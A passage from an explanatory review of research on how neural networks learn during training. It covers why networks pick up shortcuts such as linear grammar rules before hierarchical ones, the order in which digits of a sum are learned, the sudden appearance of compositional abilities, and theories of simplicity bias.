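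Experiments on ordinary text show a similar but smaller effect. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained a version of GPT-2 on English Wikipedia text in two stages. They removed sentences that help distinguish the rules, such as those with another noun between subject and verb. With none of these sentences in either stage, the network scored 56.0% on a subject-verb agreement test, where guessing would score 50%. When these sentences made up half of the first stage, it scored 61.5%.

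### Diverse sentences lead to a general rule

Complexity affects which rule a network learns, but the network may learn no general rule. Qin and colleagues link this outcome to diversity, which they define as the number of different syntax trees in the data. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" share a tree, so including both adds vocabulary but no diversity.

They varied the number of trees in the copying examples but kept the number of examples fixed. Runs counted as committed to a rule if their final OOD accuracy was above 95% or below 5%. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, the outcome depended on the number of trees. With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the networks did not commit to a rule. With 5 to 20 trees, OOD accuracy swung up and down. With at least 50 trees, the networks reliably committed to the hierarchical rule.

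The same regimes appeared when 99% of the copying examples were right-branching and only the remaining 1% varied in structure. This time, the networks in the most diverse regime committed to the linear rule. The two variables therefore have different effects:

| Copying examples | Low diversity | Intermediate diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | memorised structures | unstable | hierarchical rule |
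| 99% right-branching | memorised structures | unstable | linear rule |

Networks here memorise types of sentence rather than individual sentences. A network trained with a single centre-embedded tree applied the hierarchical rule to new sentences with that tree or a similar one. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on very different trees, which is consistent with guessing.

Ahuja and colleagues also found that diversity matters in a simpler task, where the network only has to choose the right verb form. They trained one set of networks on 120 sentence types and another on 12, with 50,000 sentences in each case. On the OOD test, the networks trained on 120 types chose the correct main verb almost every time, while those trained on 12 were right about half the time.

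Their explanation is that the hierarchical rule becomes the simplest good description of the data only when the data are varied enough. To test this, they compared grammars that could have produced each data set, using Bayes' rule:

log P(grammar | data) = log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar) + constant

The first term on the right favours grammars with fewer and simpler rules, and the second favours grammars that fit the data closely. Without the constant, the hierarchical grammar scored −1006 on the 120 sentence types and the linear grammar scored −1235, so the hierarchical grammar was the better description. On the 12 types, a crude grammar in which any kind of word can follow any other scored −172, better than the hierarchical grammar (−203) or the linear one (−220).

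The networks' behaviour matches these scores, but this is only a correlation, and it does not explain the timing. Qin and colleagues object that if the hierarchical rule is simpler, it is unclear why networks learn it after the linear one, or why results differ between random seeds. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain the delay either.

### Swings during training and differences between seeds

An average over seeds can look like steady progress even if few individual runs improve steadily. Qin and colleagues measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps and calculated the total variation of each run:

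TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ |Acc*ₜ* − Acc*ₜ*₋₁|

Here, *T* is the set of measurements, |*T*| is their number, and Acc*ₜ* is the OOD accuracy at measurement *t*. TV is the average size of the change from one measurement to the next, so it measures how unstable accuracy is, not how late it rises. In a run of 300,000 steps, which has about 150 measurements, if accuracy rises from 0% to 100% and never falls, TV is about 1/150, or 0.7 percentage points, whether the rise is early or late, sudden or gradual. If accuracy jumps up or down by 30 points at each measurement, TV is 30 points.

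On the original question-formation data, all runs developed similarly until the training loss levelled off. OOD accuracy then reached 0% in every run, which means all the networks had adopted the linear rule. This is strong evidence that the shortcut comes first. After that, the runs diverged. Many showed large swings in OOD accuracy while ID accuracy remained stable, and some still showed these swings at the end of training.

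Qin and colleagues then trained networks on five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching sentences. In every mixture, the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0%, while less stable runs often finished in between. The mixture changed how many runs settled on each rule. More balanced mixtures produced fewer stable runs and more swings. This pattern requires diverse data, because networks that memorise a few structures can be stable without following either rule.

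### Is longer training enough?

Murty and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn to generalise hierarchically "with sufficient training". But long training doesn't guarantee this. In later experiments, networks trained with the wrong objective or without centre-embedded sentences still failed to generalise hierarchically after 300,000 steps.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained question-formation networks for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Murty's, with 80 seeds per setting. When 90% of the sentences that could influence the choice of rule favoured the hierarchical one, most six-layer networks reached 100% on the OOD test, but some finished at 0%. Results remained divided across seeds even when all of these sentences favoured the hierarchical rule. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to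 too little capacity to learn either rule fully.

These results don't prove that the unsuccessful networks would never change, because the researchers gradually reduced the size of the weight updates, which gave late steps less effect than early ones. But more steps alone don't reliably lead a network to the hierarchical rule, and in an unstable run they can also move it away from the rule after it has begun to follow it.

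Long training isn't always necessary either. Qin and colleagues report that without competing kinds of sentence in the data, networks learn one of the rules immediately, with no gradual transition. A different architecture can also help. DuSell and Cotterell added a stack, a form of memory suited to nested phrases, to a transformer. Without training far beyond convergence, the modified transformer produced the entire correct question 32% of the time on average, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work.

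## In what order are the parts of a task and their combination learned?

Some networks learn the parts of a task first and their combination afterwards, much as children learn to add single digits before long numbers. Others start with a rough version of the whole answer, and the part a person would begin with is the last thing they learn. Small transformers trained on arithmetic show both patterns.

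### Addition from the highest digit down

*Shattered Compositionality* trained transformers with 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The networks read and wrote each digit as a separate symbol. Throughout training, the paper measured how often each digit of the answer was wrong.

People add the units first because a carry from the units can change the tens, and a carry from the tens can change the hundreds. The networks learned the digits in the opposite order, from the thousands to the units.

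The order in which the networks learned the digits did not depend on the output format. A network that writes 1740 from left to right has to choose the thousands digit first, so the researchers trained other networks to write the answer backwards, as 0471, which suits the direction of carrying. These networks learned the digits in the same order and took longer to converge. The order also stayed the same with other arrangements of the output digits, with reversed input digits, in networks of 20 million and 100 million parameters, and when the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text.

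The exceptions concern the units digit. Networks that encoded the positions of symbols in either of two other ways had not learned it after more than 2 million steps. In a variant whose attention runs in both directions over the symbols so far, accuracy on the units digit eventually overtook accuracy on the tens digit.

While the lower digits were still often wrong, the errors in the sum formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero, which narrowed as training went on. The networks thus seem to start with an estimate, like someone who rounds the example to 300 + 100 + 400 + 900 = 1700, and then refine it.

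### Why the highest digit is easiest to learn

The researchers explain this order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another:

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ p(*x*, *y*) log [p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*))]

It is zero if knowing *X* leaves the probabilities of *Y* unchanged.

A smaller sum shows how this applies to addition. When two random numbers between 00 and 99 are added, the hundreds digit of their sum is 1 if the sum reaches 100, and 0 otherwise. The sum reaches 100 94.5% of the time if the first number begins with 9, but only 4.5% of the time if it begins with 0. A network can therefore predict the hundreds digit fairly well from a single input digit.

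The units digit is different. Whatever the last digit of the first number, the sum is equally likely to end in any of the ten digits. One input digit becomes useful only if the network also has information about the carry:

| First number ends in | Sum ends in | If the units produce no carry | If the units produce a carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any digit | 2 to 9 | 0 or 1 |
| 7 | any digit | 7 to 9 | 0 to 6 |

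With four numbers, the units digit is even harder to learn. Knowing three of the four units digits doesn't narrow down the units digit of the sum, so without information about the carry, a network must use all four at once.

The researchers proved that four-number addition follows the same pattern. The leading digit of each input has positive mutual information with the thousands digit of the sum. No single input digit has mutual information with the hundreds, tens or units digit of the sum unless one also knows the carry out of that column.

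They propose that the network first fits the one correlation that is directly available. The thousands digit is identical to the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning it gives the network the information that makes the hundreds digit learnable. To get the hundreds digit exactly right, the network then needs the carry out of the tens column, and so on down to the units. Although a column's total determines both its digit and its carry, the carry can serve as a clue to the digit during training.

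Measurements during training fit this account. Each sharp drop in the loss came when the mutual information between an input digit and the network's prediction approached its value in the data. But these measurements don't show whether or how the network represents carries.

### Removing the highest digit

A fixed order of learning doesn't prove that the later skills depend on the earlier ones. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. In each, the network had to tell whether a few selected bits contained an odd or even number of ones. It made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had learned the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect and found that it can arise from a difference in frequency as well as from a real dependency. In their simplified model, the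 task with the larger gradient determines almost every weight update until the network has learned it.

In the experiments in *Shattered Compositionality*, removing the highest digit of a sum made it harder for the network to learn the rest, though it should have helped if the digits merely competed. The researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3 and left the other digits correct. After hundreds of thousands of steps, error rates on most of the lower digits were still near 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

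Random digits might have disrupted training in some more general way, so in another run the researchers kept all the answers correct but left errors on the thousands digit out of the loss. The lower digits still stayed near 90% error for 800,000 steps. These networks wrote their answers backwards, with the thousands digit last, so they could not have copied from it while writing the others. Learning to predict it must have helped in some other way.

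The dependence is weaker for the lower digits. When the researchers randomised the hundreds digit, networks writing from left to right still learned the tens and units, but needed about 125,000 steps for the tens and 200,000 for the units, instead of 25,000 and 40,000. Networks writing backwards struggled with the tens and failed on the units. But when the researchers randomised only the tens digit, the network still learned the units, so learning a digit doesn't always depend on learning its neighbour.

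*Skill-it!* (2023) provided an earlier hint of this dependence. Learning the tens digit of a sum improved performance on the units digit, even though the units digit can be computed without the tens.

Networks don't always learn the highest digit first and the units last. When transformers learned to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, they learned the units early, while accuracy also spread down from the highest digit. This is probably because the last digit of a product depends on only two input digits, and either one is informative by itself. For example, any whole number multiplied by 5 ends in 0 or 5.

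### Skills that interfere with each other

Sometimes a network learns several skills at once, even though the task requires applying them in a fixed order. Comparing two four-digit numbers, for example, means looking for the first digit where they differ and calling them equal only if there is none. *Shattered Compositionality* tested a network on pairs that differ in a single digit, such as 9157 and 1157. The network first improved on pairs that differ in the thousands digit. Around step 200 it got worse at them, apparently because it was learning to answer "=" when digits match, and the other three digits in these pairs do match. Later it learned to reconcile the two rules.

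In sorting, some of the interference lasted. The network had to put four numbers of three or four digits in order, so it should have compared their lengths first and then their digits from left to right. It soon learned to write numbers of the right lengths, and then learned to compare the digit positions largely in parallel. At step 150, it often ignored length when choosing the smallest number. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, it would start its answer with 2, the first digit of the largest number. The network made this error nearly 80% of the time on tests built to provoke it, though the error later became rarer.

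At the end of training, the network still made a different kind of error, in which it mixed digits from the two numbers, for instance turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. This happened in 6.6% of tests where the second and last digits implied opposite orders, as they do here, and in 3.6% of tests where they agreed. The errors disappeared when the third digits differed, so a conflict between the second and last digits isn't enough to cause them.

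The researchers also argue that skills compete during learning. When all the training numbers had four digits, the network reached 80% accuracy on first-digit comparisons after 130 steps, compared with 310 when it also had to learn about length. This evidence is less clear because the test used only four-digit numbers, and only one example in 16 in the mixed data consists entirely of such numbers. The network trained on mixed data therefore also had less relevant practice.

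Networks that learn in an unusual order can still reach a good solution. After training, the four-number adders scored between 95% and 97% on three kinds of problems that are rare in random data: sums with especially many carries, groups of nearly equal numbers, and sums close to a multiple of 1,000. Two-number adders scored 99.99% on sums with many carries.

The researchers also lengthened arithmetic word problems by up to six clauses and gave them to ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy fell as the problems grew longer, and the models sometimes left out a term or counted it twice. These failures resemble the sorting errors, but longer sums leave more room for mistakes whatever the method, and the test does not show the order in which these models learned their skills.

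### Addition first, then variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found the order one would expect from a textbook. They gave a two-layer transformer sequences such as "*c* = 1, *b* = 17, *a* = 42, *b* + 19 = ?", with sums taken modulo 59. Here the network has to look up *b* and then add 17 and 19. Its training examples included sums of two variables, of a variable and a number, and of two numbers.

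The researchers withheld about 30% of all pairs of numbers in every form. If they withheld 1 + 3, they also withheld *c* + 3 whenever *c* was 1. Certain variables also never appeared in one of the two positions in the sum.

The network learned to add plain numbers in roughly the first 5,000 steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the attention layers began to route each variable's value to the place where the network adds. Sums with a variable in an unfamiliar position remained difficult until steps 14,500 to 16,000, mainly because the routing didn't yet work for *b*. At the end of training, the network answered 99.6% of these sums correctly, and 99.4% of the sums with withheld pairs of numbers. A second run showed the same two jumps at other times, and a different variable caused the late difficulty.

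The network reused the addition it had already learned when it added variables. Its last processing stage received almost the same internal state for a plain sum as for the equivalent sum with variables. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this stage and gave it only what the attention layer extracts from two numbers, it added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The solution is fully compositional because one module does the addition wherever the numbers come from.

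Even with the addition module, the network needed practice with variables. After 30,000 steps, it generalised to sums of two variables only if training included at least about one such sum for every five plain ones. To generalise to new plain sums, it needed to train on about a quarter of all possible pairs of numbers.

Exoo and colleagues analyzed mathematically how the module helps. They assumed that addition already works and that the attention layer looks only at the two positions in the sum, then calculated the first weight update on sums with one variable. The largest term in this update connects each variable in the sum to the place where the sequence assigns its value, because fetching the correct number immediately improves the output of a working addition module. Since the proof assumes that addition works, it explains why routing can follow, but not why the network learns addition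 first.

### Learning a whole composition in coarse components

The parts a network learns one at a time need not be steps of a calculation. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that combine a sequence of operations from a group. A group is a set of reversible operations in which performing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The moves of a Rubik's cube form a group, as does addition modulo a fixed number. Given *k* operations, the network must output the single operation that has the same effect as performing them all in order.

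Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A wave with frequency *f* turns hour *n* on a 12-hour clock into the angle 2π*fn*/12, so adding hours becomes adding angles. One wave captures part of the answer, and all the waves together determine it exactly. In groups where the order in which elements are combined matters, sets of matrices called irreducible representations take the place of waves.

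Marchetti and colleagues analysed two-layer networks that start with extremely small weights. Such a network learns one of these components at a time, and its loss falls like a staircase, with long plateaus between sudden drops. The next component is always the one with the highest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(*k*+1) / (*C* *n*)^((*k*−1)/2)

Here, ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the strength of component ρ in the numerical code that represents the operations, *n* is the size of its matrices, and *C* is 1 or 2 depending on the type of component. Stronger components are therefore learned first, and among equally strong components of the same type, those with smaller matrices are learned first. The differences in score grow with the length of the sequence. If one component is twice as strong as another and otherwise alike, its score is 2³ = 8 times as high for sequences of two operations and 2⁶ = 64 times as high for sequences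 of five.

Each of these components covers the whole sequence but captures only one aspect of the result. None corresponds to combining the first two operations and then adding the third. The process resembles addition from the highest digit down, where the network also approximates the whole answer before it gets the details right.

A two-layer network has to combine all the operations at once. The paper's construction for doing this exactly in addition modulo 10 needs 30 hidden units for two numbers and 28,160 for ten. A recurrent network can combine one operation at a time, and a deeper network can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, which takes about log₂ *k* layers for a sequence of length *k*. Neither needs a width that grows exponentially with *k*. Marchetti and colleagues prove that these solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Their experiments with recurrent networks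 provide only partial evidence that it does.

### Why a combination can appear suddenly

Even if a network's accuracy on each part of a task improves smoothly, its success on the whole task may seem to come all at once. Suppose a task has four parts, and the network succeeds or fails at each one independently. When it gets each part right 50% of the time, it gets all four right in only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of cases. At 90% per part, it gets all four right in about 66% of cases. A rise of 40 percentage points on each part therefore raises accuracy on the whole task by about 60 points.

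In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations. The models learned these first, then the combinations that differed from a training combination in one property. Small blue triangles differed from every training combination in at least two properties, and the models could not draw them until around epoch 40, when they suddenly succeeded. The researchers proposed this pattern as a partial explanation for abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in large models.

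Their simplest model gives each part a fixed chance *p* of being learned at every step. The probability that a network has learned all *n* parts after *t* steps is then

P = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* = 1%, one part has a 90% chance of being learned within about 230 steps. The chance that all parts have been learned reaches 90% after about 360 steps for four parts and about 500 for sixteen. Combinations of many parts therefore appear more abruptly, but only somewhat later.

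This limits what the formula can explain, because it assumes that a combination works as soon as its parts do. Wang's network could chain facts in new ways only long after it had learned the facts, so most of that delay must have come from learning to combine them. In the image experiment, not all the parts improved smoothly either. The models drew too many red shapes until late in training because red was more common in the data, so their sudden success with small blue triangles largely reflects late progress on colour.

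In later work on similar tasks, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) examined what makes one property easier to learn than another by varying how much the colours and sizes differed. The model learned a property sooner when the visible difference was greater. If size stood out more than colour, a model prompted for a small blue circle, the one combination missing from training, first tended to draw a small red one. Its output then shifted rather abruptly towards the correct colour.

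Park and colleagues could get the correct image earlier in training by changing the model's internal states than by using ordinary prompts. Some of the suddenness may therefore come from how researchers test for an ability rather than from how the model acquires it. Ahuja similarly searched grammar networks and found a subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule while the full network still followed the linear one.

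Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, reduced the problem to a network that only has to reproduce its input. For a one-layer linear network, they could calculate how fast it learns each property *p*. The speed depends on

*aₚ* = σ*ₚ*² + μ*ₚ*²/*s*

where μ*ₚ* is the strength of the property's signal, σ*ₚ*² is the variety of its values in the data, and *s* is the number of properties. A property with a weak signal can therefore come first if its examples vary enough.

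In deeper networks, the output for an unseen combination could move towards the correct answer, turn away towards the training examples with the strongest signal, and then return, so that the OOD loss fell, rose and fell again. Yang and colleagues observed a similar reversal in a diffusion model. A temporary drop in accuracy on new combinations therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has settled on a shortcut.

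### What decides the order

A major difference between the two arithmetic experiments is that only Exoo's included training examples that needed just one part of the task. Exoo's network could learn addition from plain sums before it could look up a variable. The four-number adders trained only on complete sums, never on the total of a single column.

*Shattered Compositionality* also reports training runs in which the data made the parts of the task visible. The network needed about 60,000 steps to converge on ordinary data, about 10,000 when the training answers first regrouped the digits by column, and only 1,000 when they also gave each column's total. With the column totals, the network learned the lower three digits almost together, but it still learned the thousands digit first. Showing the parts therefore speeds up learning but does not necessarily produce the human order.

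The order also depends on how directly each part affects the error. Networks tend to learn a part early if it is common, varied or conspicuous in the data, or if a single input helps to predict it. This is one form of simplicity bias, the tendency to fit simple patterns before complex ones. It explains why networks learn the units digit early in multiplication but late in addition, although people start with the units in both.

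If a network can't get a useful training signal for one part until another is in place, it has to learn that other part first. In Exoo's task, this favours the textbook order, because routing a variable's value helps only once the addition module works. In four-number addition, it works against the textbook order, because the network uses the highest digit to learn the others.

Language models trained on ordinary text usually learn the parts of a task before their combination. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at intervals during training. Their combined tasks chained simple ones, such as putting a verb into its *-ing* form and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the models mastered the combination no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they mastered it before one of the parts,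 and in three they mastered it before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. The models' training text wasn't built around these tasks, so a combination may sometimes be easier to learn from it than a part on its own.

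## Why are shortcuts learned first?

In the grammar experiments, networks applied the linear rule before the hierarchical one, and networks trained on addition learned the thousands digit before the units digit. Researchers usually attribute this kind of order to simplicity bias, but that explains little if a pattern counts as simple just because networks learn it early. The explanation needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the order in which networks learn. Researchers have proposed several, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that they are not equivalent.

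### Strong patterns grow faster

The most exact account concerns deep linear networks. A linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Extra layers don't let it compute anything a single layer couldn't, but they change how it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out mathematically how its training proceeds in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

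They split the correlations between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*. In a network with two layers of weights, a pattern has one overall weight *a* in the first layer and another, *b*, in the second. The network has learned the pattern when the product *u* = *ab* equals *s*. Gradient descent changes the two weights at these rates:

τ d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

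τ d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

Here, τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The growth of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, both grow very slowly at first and then faster and faster. If they start out equal, their product follows

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

Solving this equation gives the time at which a pattern that starts at size *u*₀ reaches half its final strength:

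*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1)

Suppose τ = 1 and *u*₀ = 0.001. A pattern of strength 4 is half learned at *t* = ln(3999)/8, or about 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 at *t* = ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. At *t* = 1.61, the network has learned 99% of the strong pattern but only about 2.4% of the weak one.

In a network with a single layer of weights, both patterns start from zero and reach the halfway point at the same time, τ ln 2 (about 0.69τ), so the learning order in this example comes entirely from depth.

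The formulas assume uncorrelated inputs and specially arranged starting weights. Simulated linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task. But Saxe and colleagues warn that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

### What makes a shortcut strong

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers write that *s* measures how much of the training data a distinction explains. In their example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, so it has a larger *s*, and the network learns it first.

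After the network has learned what animals have in common, but before it has learned how birds differ from fish, it wrongly predicts that a salmon can fly, although no training example supports this. The error disappears once the network learns the difference. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network with a single layer of weights never makes such temporary errors in their setting.

The flying salmon is a small example of the errors that heuristics produce. A shortcut has a large *s* if it accounts for much of the variation in the training answers, whether because it applies to many examples or has a large effect on the output. An exception that changes only a few answers has a small *s*, even if it is essential to the correct rule.

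The broadest shortcut is to ignore the input and always give the same output. With squared error, the best such output is the average of the training answers. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that deep linear networks move towards this average first if they have bias terms (adjustable constants added to their calculations) and the data are suitably symmetric. They found the same early phase in networks that classify images, and signs of it in people who practised a classification task for three days.

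### When a chained inference becomes available

These theories describe outputs that the network is trained to produce. A new combination has no training answer, so how soon the network gets it right must depend on what it learns from other examples. Rydel (2026) extended the theory to this case in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*.

In Rydel's model, each entity *a* has a position **x***ₐ*, and each relation has a displacement **r**. The network has learned that *a* stands in relation *r* to *b* when

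**x***ₐ* + **r** = **x***_b*

On a street grid, for example, relation *x* might lead one block east, *y* one block north, and *z* one block diagonally north-east. Following *x* and then *y* should lead to the same place as *z*, so the displacements should obey the law **r***_z* = **r***ₓ* + **r***_y*. The network is trained only on individual facts and has to learn this law from them.

Each fact limits which positions and displacements are possible. Taken together, the facts fix some combinations of these values firmly, others weakly and some not at all. In a network with a single layer of weights, the error in a law is a sum of parts that shrink at different rates:

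error(*t*) = Σ *cₖ* e^(−λ*ₖt*/τ)

The number λ*ₖ* measures how strongly the facts constrain combination *k*, and *cₖ* is that combination's contribution to the error at the start of training. This contribution shrinks slowly if λ*ₖ* is small and never shrinks if λ*ₖ* is zero.

A network can therefore fail at a composition even after it has learned the premises. The facts may be enough to determine the law while the network is still learning it, or they may not be enough.

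Suppose every diagonal fact in training belongs to an outlying district with no east or north streets. The network can then fit these facts with a displacement of any length and direction by changing where it puts the places in that district. It can get every east, north and diagonal fact right even if the diagonal doesn't match a step east followed by a step north. But a single diagonal fact in the main grid, from the start of an east-then-north path to its end, determines the displacement for every diagonal.

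Rydel tested this in 200 artificial worlds at each of three depths. After training networks on undetermined data, he added one such linking fact to half of the runs and continued training for 2,000 epochs:

| Layers of weights | Correct new compositions with the link | Correct without the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 2.6% |

In another experiment, the networks learned two grids with the same relations but no facts connecting them. On average, they could answer at most one of 80 questions about pairs of places in different grids. A single connecting fact, which fixed the position of one grid relative to the other, raised the average to between 78 and 80. But the median three-layer network needed 2,250 epochs to reach 72 correct answers, and the median one-layer network needed 24,082. Most networks also got at least one of their original facts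 wrong along the way, though nearly all recovered.

Networks can learn to use some laws earlier than others, even when the facts determine every law. Rydel trained networks on 16 laws with different amounts of supporting evidence and predicted when each would start to work, using only the data and the starting weights. The median error was zero epochs. In networks with a single layer of weights, the slowest law took 5.4 times as long as the fastest, but with three layers it took only 1.2 times as long. All the patterns in Saxe's single-layer example develop together, but Rydel's single-layer networks learned the laws at different times because the facts in Rydel's worlds overlap. A learning order can therefore arise without depth, and depth can also reduce the differences in timing.

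The theory covers only linear networks and relations that add up like steps on a map. The random facts in Wang's experiments don't add up this way, since no fixed displacement leads from every person to their spouse. But the difference between a rule that is learned slowly and one that the training data leave undetermined matters beyond this theory. In the grammar experiments, for example, the training questions alone do not determine whether the linear or the hierarchical rule is correct.

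### Averages, then pairs, then larger groups

Nonlinear networks rarely allow such exact solutions, so researchers have studied which statistics of the data a network uses at each stage of training. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) proposed that classifiers use simple statistics before complex ones, a hypothesis called the distributional simplicity bias.

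For images, the simplest of these statistics are means, which give the average picture of each class. Covariances describe how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher moments describe relationships that means and covariances miss, including those among three or more pixels.

Refinetti and colleagues first analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. The position of the line at first depended only on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher moments. The line remained straight throughout, so the neuron was using more of the information in the data rather than learning a more complex kind of function.

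They then made three imitations of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One consisted of random images with the correct means and covariances for each class. The others came from two image generators, one more realistic than the other. The researchers trained the same image network on the real photographs and on each imitation, and always tested it on real photographs:

| Training images | Same test accuracy as with real photographs |
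|---|---|
| Correct means and covariances only | for about 50 steps |
| Less realistic generator | for about 1,000 steps |
| More realistic generator | for about 2,000 steps |

Simple statistics are therefore enough to produce the network's accuracy early in training. But this does not prove that a network trained on real photographs relies on them, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

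Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this directly by training networks on real images and evaluating them on altered ones. In one test, they edited images from one class, such as airplanes, to have the means and covariances of another, such as birds. A network that did not use these statistics would rarely choose the new class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network chose it for more than 40% of the edited images, compared with 10% for random guessing.

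In the other test, they generated images that had the correct low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. The images based on CIFAR-10 look nothing like airplanes or birds to a person, but networks early in training could often classify them. On some data sets, certain networks did better on images with independently chosen pixels than on real ones.

The networks later became less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy in these tests often fell below chance. This is stronger evidence than the imitation experiment because it shows that the networks relied on a simple cue at first and less later.

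### From pixels to words

In text, the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words), pairs and longer groups play the same role as moments. Belrose and colleagues proved this equivalence, then tested the Pythia language models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) on four kinds of random text at many points during training. In the simplest, each token appeared with its usual frequency, regardless of its neighbours. In the others, each token depended only on the one, two or three tokens before it.

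The models first learned to predict the text that was based on single tokens, then the text that was based on pairs. In both cases, the loss reached a low point between about 64 and 256 steps and then rose until about step 1,000, as it would if the models had started to use longer patterns in their predictions. The loss later fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the statistics of a text from its earlier parts. The loss did not rise this way on the text that was based on longer groups of tokens.

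*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar order for transformers trained on ordinary text. Errors that depend on interactions between a few tokens levelled off while the networks were still learning interactions among many tokens.

This can partly explain why the linear rule comes first in grammar. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", both rules match the verb with a single noun, but the network needs the rest of the sentence to identify *zebra* as the subject. The hierarchical rule is complex because of the number of words that matter, not the distance between the noun and the verb.

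A related tendency, spectral bias, is that networks usually learn the slowly changing parts of a function before the quickly changing ones. When a network learns a wavy curve, for example, it usually fits the broad waves before the small ripples. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for studying how models develop during training, point out that spectral bias is about the function a network computes, while distributional simplicity bias is about the statistics of the data. Neither is a more general version of the other.

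### Memorised tables don't fit the pattern

These theories explain why networks learn heuristics early, but they explain less well why networks memorise tables early. A table is complex by all their measures, because each entry can depend on the entire input and need not resemble any other entry. A deep linear network learns what many items share before it learns what is unique to one. But Wang's transformer memorised its training answers long before it could chain facts reliably.

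The facts in Wang's experiment are random, so no broad pattern comes close to giving all the right answers. The network had to either store the answers or perform two lookups in sequence. Gradient descent can improve each stored answer directly from its own training question, but the two lookups help only when they work together, much as fetching a variable's value helped Exoo's network only once it could add. This is likely one reason the network learned the table of stored answers first, even though the table was not simple.

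The theories also do not explain why a network would later stop using a table. In Saxe's equations, the remaining error, *s* − *ab*, drives learning, and a table that contains the answer to every training question leaves almost no error.

### A short rule can be slow to learn

Some rules are easy to state but very hard for a network to learn, so the solution with the shortest description is not necessarily the simplest for the network. One example is parity, the task of telling whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used this task to compare transformers with simpler feed-forward networks. About half of the input bits mattered, and the networks had to learn which.

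There are 184,756 ways to choose the 10 relevant bits of a 20-bit input. Specifying one choice takes less than 18 bits of information, whereas a table of answers for every possible input would take more than a million. The rule is also compositional, because the network could go through the relevant bits one by one and keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

Gradient descent, however, has little to work with. If all inputs are equally likely, even nine of the ten relevant bits don't help to predict the answer. The different notions of simplicity therefore lead to different predictions:

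| What counts as simple | Prediction for a parity of 10 bits |
|---|---|
| Strong linear correlation with the answer | A linear network can't learn it |
| Statistics that involve few parts of the input | Learned late |
| An answer that rarely changes with the input | Learned late |
| A short description | Learned early |

In Paren's experiments, feed-forward networks had more difficulty with longer parities, given the same amount of data and training. Transformers coped better with noisy answers but struggled with long parities even with a lot of data. Parity is simple to describe at any length, so a short description is a poor guide to what a network learns first.

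According to Paren, parity is hard because it doesn't break down into simpler correlations that the network could learn along the way. Addition does have such correlations, because single input digits partly predict the thousands digit (their mutual information with it is positive). Intermediate results split one hard problem into several easier ones without making the rule any shorter, which may also be why showing the column totals sped up the learning of addition so much.

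Paren avoids arguments about the word "simple" by using two terms from earlier research. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which it gives the right answer, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. A network can learn a shortcut before the correct rule because the shortcut is more available, even if it is less predictive.

### Rules as compression

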